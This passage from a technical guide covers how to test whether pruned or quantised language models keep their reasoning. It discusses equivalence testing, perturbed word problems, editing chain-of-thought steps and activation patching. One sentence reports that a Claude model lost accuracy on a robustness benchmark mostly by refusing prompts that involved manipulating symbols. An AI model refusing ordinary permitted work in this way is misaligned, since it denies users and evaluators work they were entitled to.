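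Very easy items have the opposite problem. When the original model solves an item by a wide margin, an alteration can weaken the model considerably before the answer changes. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, and the result never changed on 5,604 of them. They suggest leaving such questions out of future tests because they take time to run and rarely flip. Leaving them out is sensible for mild alterations, but about 14% of the flips in a 4-bit version were on questions their method would have removed. A heavier alteration may break more of the items that the original always solves.

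An evaluator who keeps only the items that the original model got right should choose them from one set of runs and score both models on new runs. If the original solves every item 80% of the time, the items it solved in one run will score 100% in that run and about 80% in the next, even if nothing has been altered.

### Showing that an ability is preserved

In the worked example, the test did not detect a difference, but the data are compatible with a loss of 3.5 points. Reporting this as "no loss of reasoning" would be a mistake. It would also encourage people to use small tests, since almost any alteration would pass on 30 items.

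To support a claim that little has changed, the evaluator can use two one-sided tests (TOST), an equivalence procedure that assumes an important difference and requires evidence against it. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The null hypothesis of one test is that the changed model is worse by at least the margin, and that of the other is that it is better by at least that much. According to *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the models count as equivalent if the larger of the two p-values is below 0.05, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margin on both sides.

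With a margin of 2 points, the example gives

$$z_{\text{worse}} = \frac{2-1.5}{1.02} \approx 0.49, \qquad z_{\text{better}} = \frac{2+1.5}{1.02} \approx 3.4.$$

The second value easily rules out a gain of 2 points, but the first has a p-value of 0.31, so a loss of 2 points remains quite possible. The 90% interval runs from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 3.2. The evaluator has neither detected a loss nor shown that the models are equivalent, and should report that the test was too small. Singh found the same outcome at the same margin in 69% of comparisons involving older community models and 78% of those involving newer ones.

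If 50 items had flipped in each direction, the interval would have been 1.6 points either way and the models would have passed. Their answers would still have differed on 100 items, so equivalent accuracy does not mean that the models give the same answers.

If 10% of items flip, the margin is 2 points and there is no true difference, an 80% chance of passing requires about 2,140 items. Singh's tables give lower numbers because their formula uses 0.84 where a two-sided test needs 1.28. With those lower numbers, the chance of passing is only 60%. If the changed model is truly 1 point worse, the requirement rises to about 6,200 items, because the test must then distinguish a 1-point loss from a 2-point loss.

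The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results, and the choice is a judgement about how large a difference matters. The example would have passed with a margin of 4 points. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies its margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale partly by noting that human raters usually disagree by more than that. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares puzzles in English and Korean, allows 10 points. Four of its models show a detectable difference between the languages, of up to 4.8 points, and still count as equivalent. A difference can be real and too small to matter, but someone who relies on a model for arithmetic might well object to losing 4.8 points.

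## Changing the question or the written steps and watching the answer

A paired comparison can show that a changed model gets as many right answers as the original, but not how either model reached them. The questions in GSM8K have been public since 2021, so a model may have been trained on them. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, notes that leading models score above 95% on this test and warns that they may solve familiar problems with memorised solution templates. A model can also use a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the test but would fail on other problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes research from the Santa Fe Institute in which reasoning models did well on carefully designed visual puzzles by using surface-level shortcuts.

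To test for recall and shortcuts, the evaluator changes one part of the question or one step in the written solution and predicts what should happen to the answer.

### Altering the question

The table shows three invented edits to the earlier problem, in which three crates hold 12 apples each and someone takes away 5, leaving 31.

| Edit | Altered problem | Right answer | Telltale wrong answer |
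|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | 4 crates of 15 apples, 7 taken away | 53 | 31, recalled from the old problem |
| Irrelevant addition | As before, but 2 of the apples are smaller than the rest | 31 | 29, from subtracting the 2 as well |
| Changed method | As before, but someone takes 5 apples from each crate | 21 | 31, from the old method |

Changing the numbers exposes a model that has memorised the answer, but not one that always multiplies the first two numbers and subtracts the third, because that rule still gives the correct answer, 53. Changing the method exposes the second model, since the problem now requires subtracting before multiplying. Adding an irrelevant number tests whether the model uses every number in the question.

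An altered model should be tested alongside the original, on both the old questions and versions with new numbers. In a hypothetical example, the original scores 90% on the old questions and 88% on the new ones, while a pruned model scores 86% and 61%. Pruning lowers the score by only 4 points on the old questions but by 27 on the new ones. The pruned model may have kept many memorised answers while losing much of its ability to work answers out.

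### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times. It tested 25 models and found that accuracy was consistently lower on the 5,000 new questions than on the 100 originals. In a separate set called GSM-NoOp, it added a statement that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. The paper argued that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

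Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models on the new names and numbers. Their analysis allows each template to have its own difficulty:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bV + u_g$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a right answer, $V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original question, and $u_g$ is the difficulty of template $g$. If $b$ is negative, the new versions are harder for the model. The estimate of $b$ differed significantly from zero in only 8 of the 20 models, with its uncertainty measured by drawing whole templates at random 2,000 times.

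This weakens the claim that all the models had the same problem, but it doesn't show that the other 12 were unaffected. With only 100 templates, the test can easily miss a small loss. Eight significant results are well above the one or so expected by chance in 20 tests, although the tests are not independent because all the models answered the same questions.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contain larger numbers than the originals. They measured this with $\gamma$, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in a question. A problem with 3 crates, 12 apples and 5 taken away has $\gamma \approx 2.26$. With 47 crates, 128 apples and 95 taken away, $\gamma$ is about 5.76. Both problems are solved the same way, but the arithmetic in the second is much harder. When they added $\gamma$ to the equation, the difference between old and new questions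 was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

They argue that arithmetic failures should not count as reasoning errors. This is fair when the claim is about choosing the right steps, but someone who relies on a pruned model for word problems also needs correct arithmetic. The two are also hard to separate. Długosz and colleagues cite work on GSM-Ranges, a version of GSM8K with a wider range of numbers, which found that large numbers often lead models to choose worse steps, even when an external tool does the calculation.

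The gap between old and new questions disappeared for Microsoft's phi-2 when the prompt had it write Python code and an interpreter did the arithmetic, which suggests that arithmetic was its main weakness. The gap disappeared for Google's gemma-2b when the prompt led it to list the given quantities before solving the problem, so that model may have had trouble keeping track of them. Llama 3 8B often gave no answer to the reworded prompts. These explanations are tentative, because a model can also be sensitive to formatting for other reasons.

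All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and most are now old. The reanalysis also leaves out the questions with added irrelevant statements, where *GSM-Symbolic* reported its largest drops in accuracy.

### Distractions, extra steps and newer models

An irrelevant statement makes a question longer and adds numbers, and either change alone might cause errors. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) therefore built two sets of questions for Llama 3.3 70B. One contains distracting statements like those in GSM-NoOp, which they recreated because the original set is not public. The other contains neutral descriptions with the same numbers and length in tokens. If a model fails more often on the distracting set, length and extra numbers cannot explain the difference. Their measurements inside the model suggest that distracting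 statements mainly disrupt the model's choice of operations.

Qu and Gomes used a similar control for questions that need a different method. GSM-P1, from the original GSM-Symbolic work, adds a clause that requires one more calculation. They paired each of its questions with a version whose added clause is equally long but requires no calculation. Llama answered both versions correctly in 3,763 pairs from 87 templates, so it often distinguished clauses that required a calculation from those that didn't. This only mildly tests changing the method, because the model can follow the familiar solution and add a step. The crate example requires a different solution, because the subtraction moves inside the multiplication.

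Altering the text of a problem lowers accuracy much more for some newer models than for others. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 structural changes to the text of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% for an open Qwen3 reasoning model with 30 billion parameters and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Accuracy also fell by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, but mostly because it refused to process prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these refusals from failed reasoning.

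The small losses of GPT-5.4 and Gemini do not rule out recall. These edits change how a published problem looks, but a model could still match it to an answer from its training data. Changing the numbers in the problem would be a better test for recall.

Even typing errors can reduce accuracy. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added simulated keyboard errors to 100 questions per task. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 88% to 77% on yes-or-no reading questions and from 95% to 79% on questions about everyday physical situations. With thinking mode on, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 14.7 points across tasks, the largest loss among the leading models tested. The paper concludes that reasoning makes models more sensitive to such errors, but 100 questions per task is a small sample for comparing the two modes. In a maths problem, the evaluator also has to check that a typing error hasn't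 changed a number, since the old answer would then be wrong.

### Cutting, rewording and replacing the written steps

Altered questions test whether the model can solve a problem, but not whether it uses the steps it writes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues introduced early answering and step removal in 2023 to test whether a model needs its chain of thought. In early answering, the evaluator cuts the solution off after each step in turn and makes the model answer. This shows after which step the model can first give the right answer.

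Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems with all its written steps and 85 with none of them. The steps can account for only a small part of its accuracy. If it solves only 10 without them, they matter far more. But even when a model can give an answer early, the later steps it wrote may still have had an effect. They could have confirmed the answer or even led the model away from it.

Another test rewords the steps but keeps their meaning. If the answer changes, it depended on the exact wording and not only on the content. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, used a related edit that rewrites a quantity in different units. In one problem, a jogging time of 240 minutes becomes the equivalent 14,400 seconds. Even medium-sized models lost more than 5% of their accuracy after changes of this kind. But the model then has to convert seconds into hours instead of minutes into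 hours, so part of the loss may come from harder arithmetic, which an ordinary rewording avoids.

Replacing the steps with filler text, such as a row of dots, tests whether their content matters. Each extra token gives the network more computation before it answers, so accuracy may improve even if the tokens mean nothing. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. It also reports that Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones without reducing performance on a formal reasoning task. These results show that meaningful steps are not always necessary, but finding out whether a particular model ignores its steps on a particular problem requires testing that model.

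Outsiders can run such tests most easily on open models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative results from small open models may not apply to the newest systems.

### The True-Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of individual steps. They treated each sentence as a step and changed its numbers by 1, 2 or 3, or deleted the sentence if it had no numbers. They then used early answering to measure how much this changed the probability that the model gave to its own final answer.

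A step may seem unimportant only because an earlier sentence contains the same information. To allow for this, they ran the test once with the earlier steps intact and once with altered numbers in those steps as well. Let $C$ be the earlier steps and $C'$ their altered version, and let $s$ be the step under test and $s'$ its altered version. If $P$ is the probability of the model's final answer, the True-Thinking Score is

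$$\text{TTS}(s) = \frac{1}{2}\Big(|P(C,s)-P(C,s')| + |P(C',s)-P(C',s')|\Big).$$

In an invented example, altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.10 when they contain wrong numbers. The step's score is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.50)/2, or 0.26. The model doesn't need this step if the earlier ones are correct, but can use it to reach the answer if they are not. A test that used only intact earlier steps would have given the step a score of 0.02.

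Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it has very little effect on the answer, which the revised version of their paper defines as a score of at most 0.005. Nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote on MATH, a set of competition problems, were decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. A few steps had large effects. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, only 6.4% of steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3.

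Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, and some were checks. In one solution, Nemotron3-Nano simplified an expression to cot *x* and then checked the result. Altering the numbers in the check changed the probability of cot *x* by less than one part in a billion. This is good evidence that the check did not affect the answer, but the check could add little because the answer was already in the text.

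A low score is harder to interpret for a step near the start of a solution. The model may give the final answer a probability near zero that early, whether or not the step is intact. The step would then score close to zero even if all the later work depended on it. The model has to answer immediately after the step, so the test does not measure any effect the step has on what the model would have written next. This may partly explain why later steps tend to score higher. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture every way a step affects the answer.

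They also removed steps from finished solutions and asked the model for the answer again. Accuracy stayed nearly the same when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. This supports the ranking, but later steps may contain the results of deleted ones, and the model might not have been able to write those later steps without the earlier ones.

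A training experiment gives better evidence that some steps are unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 solutions from which they had removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while the average solution shrank from 732 tokens to 488. That is a reduction of one-third, although the abstract reports it as 66%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76% to 87% and length fell from 349 tokens to 279.

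### One wrong sum and three responses

Jia and Mu begin with a problem that the model solved correctly in at least three steps. They change one step, delete everything after it, and have the model finish the solution from there. Because the model writes the later steps again, their method can detect effects of the change that pass through those steps.

In their example, the original step is "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8." They change it to "She buys 7 more apples. Total = 5 + 7 = 12." The new sum is correct, so the model can find the error only by comparing the step with the question or with earlier steps. Suppose the problem then asks what the apples are worth at 2 dollars each, a question added here to make the responses easier to tell apart.

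| Response | How the solution continues | Final answer | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the edit | Uses 8 apples without comment | 16 | The answer did not depend on the altered step |
| Corrects the edit | Notes that the question says 3, not 7, then uses 8 | 16 | The model compared the step with other text and rejected it |
| Carries the edit forward | Uses 12 apples | 24 | The answer depended on the altered step |

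Whether the model ignores the altered step or corrects it, the final answer is the same, so accuracy cannot distinguish the two responses. A model that ignores the step may be working from the question or from another step that contains the right number. If the model corrects the step, the edit has affected what it writes but not its final answer.

An answer of 24 is wrong for the original problem, but it is informative because the model had to multiply 12 by 2 to get it. If the question had asked only for the number of apples, the model could have copied 12 from the line above. An answer of 19 would fit neither 8 apples nor 12, and would suggest that the edit had disrupted the solution in some other way. It is therefore best to choose an edit that leads to one particular wrong answer after further calculation, and to count how often the model gives that answer.

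Jia and Mu instead put every wrong final answer in the third category. As a check, they measured what share of the words and numbers found only in the altered step reappeared in the continuation. On GSM8K, the average share was 38% when the final answer was wrong and 27% when the model ignored the edit. This supports their interpretation on average, but individual wrong answers may have other causes.

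### Harder problems and inserted errors

Jia and Mu tested three models on GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult tasks that include logic puzzles and arithmetic. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the GSM8K solutions they changed numbers or operators, and in the MMLU and BBH solutions they changed the text, for example by confidently asserting a wrong answer. The table gives accuracy before any edit, followed by the share of edited solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

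| Test | Gemma: accuracy | Gemma: wrong after edit | Llama: accuracy | Llama: wrong after edit | Distilled Qwen: accuracy | Distilled Qwen: wrong after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 55.3% | 12.4% | 38.5% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 40.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 2.7% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% | 40.1% | 65.5% | 20.2% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, an inserted error changed the answer more often on tests that were harder for the model. Jia and Mu conclude that the answer depends on the written steps in hard tasks but mostly not in easy ones. They found the same pattern among MMLU subjects, which all use the same format. An inserted error changed Gemma's answer 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology, where it normally answers 93% of questions correctly, and 49.5% of the time in abstract algebra, where it normally answers 38% correctly.

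Some of this pattern may come from guessing. With four options per question, a model that knows 17% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 38%, so more than half of its right answers will be lucky guesses. Jia and Mu edited only solutions that had reached the right answer, and almost any edit could change a lucky guess. By the same calculation, only about one in forty right answers in high-school psychology is a guess.

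The difference was even larger on arithmetic with free-form answers, which leave little room for guessing. Changing numbers made Gemma's answer wrong in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on BBH's multistep arithmetic. Adding 1 to a number caused about as many wrong answers as doubling it.

The kind of edit mattered on multistep arithmetic, where changes to the text made only 18.6% of the answers wrong. An evaluator who used only text edits on that task would have concluded that the answers depended much less on the written steps than other kinds of edit indicated. Across all tasks, however, Jia and Mu report that the kind of edit accounts for 0.8% of the variation their statistical model explains, and task difficulty for 98.8%.

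The distilled Qwen model rarely ended with a wrong answer after an edit, even on problems that were hard for it. Jia and Mu attribute this to training that taught it to check its work. But they edited only the steps it wrote after its long initial reasoning. If that reasoning was still in the input, the model could have taken the right answer from there. The model's 38.5% accuracy on GSM8K is also far below the roughly 85% others have published, possibly because Jia and Mu used greedy decoding.

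Their labels also need some caution. They used a language model to judge whether each right answer came from ignoring the error or correcting it, and the share it classed as ignored ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how its instructions were worded. Two human annotators later agreed on 97% of 500 cases and found many fewer corrections than the model had. The count of wrong answers was more reliable except on BBH, where the scoring program sometimes misread answers given as words or letters. In a random sample of 60 cases, the annotators put the share of wrong answers on BBH at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. The lower figure was still above those for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

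Errors in GSM8K solutions can have a much larger effect than Jia and Mu found. Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models the beginning of a correct GSM8K solution, with or without a wrong equation such as "9 × 4 = 15". The wrong equations reduced the smallest models' accuracy by 50 to 60%, while larger models lost much less. The smallest model had 3 billion parameters, about a third as many as Gemma 2 9B, and the solutions came from the dataset instead of the model under test. Either difference could help explain the larger effect. Adding unnecessary sentences reduced even the smallest models' accuracy by no more than 6%, so extra text is unlikely to explain most of the loss from wrong equations.

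### Reading changed and unchanged answers

Neither a changed nor an unchanged answer proves whether the model was reasoning through its written steps. The answer may change only because the edited text disrupted the model. When Jia and Mu inserted sentences asserting a wrong answer into Llama's GSM8K solutions, 97.7% of the continuations were empty. Llama seems to have treated the assertion as the end of the solution and stopped. Jia and Mu counted these responses as wrong but left them out of their main comparison.

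A neutral edit of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from editing the text itself. For the apple problem, the evaluator could change "She buys 3 more apples" to "She gets 3 extra apples" and leave the sum unchanged. Suppose neutral edits change 8% of the answers and wrong numbers change 30%. The difference of 22 points is a better estimate of the effect of the errors than 30%. Making both edits at the same point in the same problem's solution allows a paired comparison. Position matters because an early error can affect more of the later steps. In Jia and Mu's results for Gemma, 33.5% of edits a quarter of the way through led to wrong answers, compared with 22.5% of edits three-quarters of the way through.

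It also helps to choose problems that the model cannot solve without written steps. The evaluator can ask for ten immediate answers and ten full solutions to each problem, then keep the problems where the immediate answers are nearly always wrong and the full solutions nearly always right. The test itself should use new runs. If the model's answer to one of these problems stays the same after a step is altered, it is unlikely that the model could have answered correctly from the start. But it may have worked the problem out again after the altered step. To check for this, the evaluator should also ask for an answer immediately after that step. If the model is right when it can continue but wrong when it must answer at once, it probably used the later steps to recover.

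An altered model that depends more on its written steps than the original did may be damaged. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of inserted errors change the original model's answer, and removing a layer raises that share to 35%. The pruned model may have lost its ability to solve these problems directly or to notice a wrong number. Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three tests, and inserted errors changed its answers more often on each. The evaluator should therefore compare the original and pruned models on problems that both solve reliably, and report immediate-answer accuracy alongside the result. If the pruned model keeps its accuracy but inserted errors change its answers less often than before, it may be relying more on remembered answers. The evaluator can test this by changing the numbers in the problems.

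## Changing activations and measuring the answer

Editing a written step tests only the computation that passes through the text. A model that immediately answers "(7 + 5) - 6" writes no steps, and a model that writes steps still computes each one inside its layers. To test this internal computation, researchers change an activation while the model runs and check whether the answer changes as predicted. The usual method is activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one problem into a run on another.

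### Copying an activation from one problem to another

Activation patching needs two prompts that match closely but have different correct answers. For example, the prompts could be "(7 + 5) - 6", whose answer is 6, and "(7 + 5) - 4", whose answer is 8. By convention, the first is called the clean prompt and the second is called the corrupted prompt, although the second is also a valid problem.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
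2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the scores it gives to "6" and "8".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and one token position, overwrite the activation with the saved one from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the scores have moved towards the clean answer.
5. Repeat for other layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) and *PatchLens* (2026) describe the same three runs. *PatchLens* adapts the method for non-experts.

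The scores in question are logits, the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other, here "6" minus "8". Suppose the three runs give these values:

| Run | Logit difference | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | "6" is 20 times as probable as "8" |
| Corrupted | −2 | "8" is 7.4 times as probable as "6" |
| Patched | 1 | "6" is 2.7 times as probable as "8" |

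The normalised effect expresses the movement as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1-(-2)}{3-(-2)} = 0.6$$

The patch moved the model 60% of the way to the clean result. An effect of 0 means no movement, and values below 0 or above 1 are possible. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) still describes this normalisation as standard. The paper divides the mean movement over all pairs by the mean gap, so one pair with a tiny gap can't dominate the average.

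Some patches have a known result, which makes them a good test of the code. Copying the whole residual stream at every position of one layer must give an effect of exactly 1, and so must copying it at the last position after the final layer. A large effect at the end of the network is therefore expected, because the clean run has already computed the answer by then.

A patch can only trace what differs between the prompts. Both prompts here contain 7 + 5, so a component that computes the sum will not show up. To look for it, the evaluator could use "(7 + 3) - 6" as the corrupted prompt. However, the answer to "(7 + 5) - 6" already appears in the prompt, so a patch that copies the "6" forward could raise the score of "6" without any subtraction.

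With a better source prompt, the evaluator can determine what the copied activation carries. Suppose the evaluator copies the activation from "(5 + 5) - 9", whose answer is 1, into "(7 + 5) - 4". None of the possible results below appears in either prompt.

| If the copied activation carries | The patched model should answer |
|---|---|
| The final answer, 1 | 1 |
| The last number, 9 | 12 − 9 = 3 |
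| The sum, 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Nothing relevant | 8 |

### Fluent text, answer scores and generated answers

A patch can turn "The answer is 8" into "The answer is 6" without changing the repetition or coherence score, so the evaluator has to measure the answer itself.

The scores can also change when the model's output does not. If the patched logit difference were −0.5, the effect would be 0.3, but greedy decoding would still produce "8". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend continuous measures when searching for relevant components, because many components may each contribute a little. They trust the logit difference most. Probabilities are harder to compare between patches, since adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Accuracy is a good measure for confirming a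 finding, because what usually matters is whether the model answers correctly.

The logit difference can still mislead. The corrupted run strongly favours "8", so a patch that simply damages the model will lower the score of "8" and look like progress towards "6". These invented probabilities cover the ten digits:

| | "6" | "8" | Each other digit | Logit difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
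| Corrupted run | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.02 | −2 | |
| Patch that favours "6" | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Patch that damages the model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.4 |

For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's score separately. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions and measures how far the correct option's logit rises relative to the average of all four options. It also records whether that logit becomes the highest. Applied to the ten digits here, the first measure gives a rise of 1.3 for the patch that favours "6" and a fall of 1.1 for the damaging patch.

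There are three common ways to read off the answer. One is first-token scoring, which compares the logits at the point where the answer should begin, as in the earlier one-digit arithmetic test. It is fast, but it fails if both answers begin with the same token. In a model that splits numbers into digits, 31 and 36 both begin with "3", so their logit difference is zero in every run.

Teacher-forced scoring can distinguish 31 from 36. It works like option scoring, with the complete answers as the options. It is called teacher-forced because the model predicts each token from the supplied text instead of its own. The method compares only the answers the evaluator supplies, so it can't rule out that the patched model would write 32, or no number at all.

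In free generation, the patched model writes its response and the evaluator extracts the answer. This is the only one of the three methods that shows what a user would see, but it misses small shifts in the scores, and loops or parsing errors can affect the result. If the model writes steps first, it may also recompute the answer after the patch, much as it can recover from an edited step. The evaluator should state whether the patch applies only to the prompt or also to each newly generated token.

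A sensible procedure is to search with one of the scoring methods and confirm the result with free generation. The evaluator should then report separately how often the answer changes from 8 to the predicted answer and how often it changes to something else.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The example copies a clean activation into a corrupted run to test sufficiency, meaning whether that activation is enough to restore the clean answer. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests necessity, meaning whether the model needs the original activation to keep its clean answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call these tests denoising and noising, respectively, and stress that they are not symmetric. The table shows the results for an invented component, A, that works with another component, B, when the prompts change the state of both.

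| How the answer depends on A and B | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | Nothing changes | The answer breaks |
| Either one is enough | The answer returns | Nothing changes |

An evaluator who ran only one of these tests could wrongly conclude that A plays no part.

Whether a component is sufficient also depends on the rest of the run. In the arithmetic example, a patch may change the answer to 6 only because the corrupted prompt also supplies 7 + 5. A late component can be sufficient because it has already received the results of earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Restoring its last neuron brings back the answer, even though that neuron normally depends on an earlier component to carry "Nobel" forward.

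An evaluator with an original and a changed model can also copy activations from one to the other on the same prompt. *Weight Patching* (2026) does this with a specialised model and its base model. Suppose the original model correctly answers 6, a pruned version answers 3, and copying the original's state at a middle layer into the pruned model restores the 6. The pruned model's remaining layers can still produce the right answer from the original's state, so at least part of the damage lies earlier. This test shows where useful information takes effect during the run, but not which weights produced it.

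### Reasoning steps that leave no text

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) intervened on models trained with two methods, Coconut and CODI, to reason in vectors instead of words. Coconut feeds the model's final-layer vector back in as the next input, without choosing a token. CODI trains a model to compress written reasoning into such vectors by matching the internal states of a teacher that writes its steps out. Each model took six latent steps and was built on GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama or a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

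In the first experiment, they replaced one step's vector with zeros, let the later steps run as usual, and counted how often the final answer changed. On GSM8K, several models changed 10 to 20% or more of their answers. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the figure was mostly below 10%. Some steps, often those in the middle, mattered more than others. Coconut models were generally more sensitive than CODI models, and models built on stronger networks were less sensitive.

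This is direct evidence that some answers depend on individual latent steps. However, 80 to 90% of the answers did not change when the step was missing. Li and colleagues also suggest that arithmetic relies more on intermediate computation than commonsense questions do, but the answer format may explain part of the difference. A disturbed model choosing among five options will often pick the same one again by chance, while a disturbed calculation can produce almost any number. The count of changed answers also includes changes from one wrong answer to another.

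To check that the result did not depend on using zeros, the researchers tried five other replacements, including average vectors and added noise, on a CODI version of Llama. The same steps stood out, although weaker disturbances changed fewer answers. Copying the step from a matched problem would be a stronger test, because the researchers could predict which new answer should appear.

Next, they applied early answering to the latent steps. Most of the commonsense questions that a model could solve were solved within the first few steps, while results on GSM8K often kept improving up to the sixth. But their measure counts a problem as solved once any stop so far has given the right answer, so it can never fall and it counts lucky guesses as solutions. With five options, six independent random guesses would include the right answer 74% of the time. The model's six answers are not independent,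 so lucky guesses inflate the results less than this, but the curves still don't show how accurate the model is at each step.

They also measured how zeroing one step changed the model's teacher-forced probabilities for the correct answer at each later step. For comparison, they ran the same analysis on models that write their reasoning. In written reasoning, a step mostly affected the next one, whereas in latent reasoning its influence often skipped to later steps, sometimes directly to the last. The graphs show only the strongest outgoing link from each step, but summary statistics based on all links show the same contrast.

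The final experiment used questions that a model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. Teacher-forced scores heavily favoured one answer from early on. A probe, which reads information from the internal vector, found support for both answers until a sharp drop at the last step. Whether the model has "decided" early therefore depends on how one reads its state. The probe result is hard to interpret, partly because the paper describes the probe as a fixed prompt in one place and a trained classifier in another. A trained classifier can find information that the model never uses.

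As with written steps, removing the fourth latent step can change the final output even when the answer is readable after the second. An early readable answer therefore doesn't show that later steps are unused, and the same caution applies to models with looped layers. The evidence comes from small models fixed at six latent steps, so longer latent reasoning may behave differently.

### Activations outside their normal range

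The earlier warning about setting activations to zero applies to other interventions too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many methods often push activations outside their normal range, and notes that some experiments multiply internal features by up to 15. These unusual activations may be harmless, or they may trigger pathways the model does not normally use.

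Using real prompts reduces the risk. Zhang and Nanda took a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives something to Mary, and compared corrupting it by swapping a name with corrupting it by adding random noise to the name's vector. GPT-2 small has attention heads, parts of a layer that move information between tokens, that copy the right name to the end of the prompt. On clean prompts, these heads gave Mary's name an average of 0.58 of their attention. Swapping a name kept this pattern but reversed the names' roles, while noise split the attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that guide this copying recovered the whole logit difference between the names after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

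The evaluator can also compare the patched activation with normal ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared the length and direction of the vectors, and its interventions kept the length within the normal range. More usefully, it made similar changes at the next token position. Those changes moved the activations about as far from their original values but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation for the effect. The evaluator can also test for general disruption by making a random change of the same size at the same place.

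Distance from normal activations is not enough to tell whether an intervention's success is genuine, though. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could produce the expected answer when an intervention activated them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures were worse than chance at identifying these false successes, which tended to lie closer to normal activations than the genuine ones.

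An alternative is to repeat the intervention while holding later neurons within the ranges seen in normal runs with the same answer. If the answer's margin disappears, the margin depended on abnormal activity. This test worked well when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

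In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found no successful full-activation patch that relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. This is reassuring for the basic method, but the same criterion detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases with unusual combinations.

### Components that compensate for one another

When a researcher disables one of the name-copying heads, other heads that normally contribute little partly take over its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that these backup heads restore about 0.7 of the lost effect. A component that adds 2 to the logit difference would then appear to add only 0.6.

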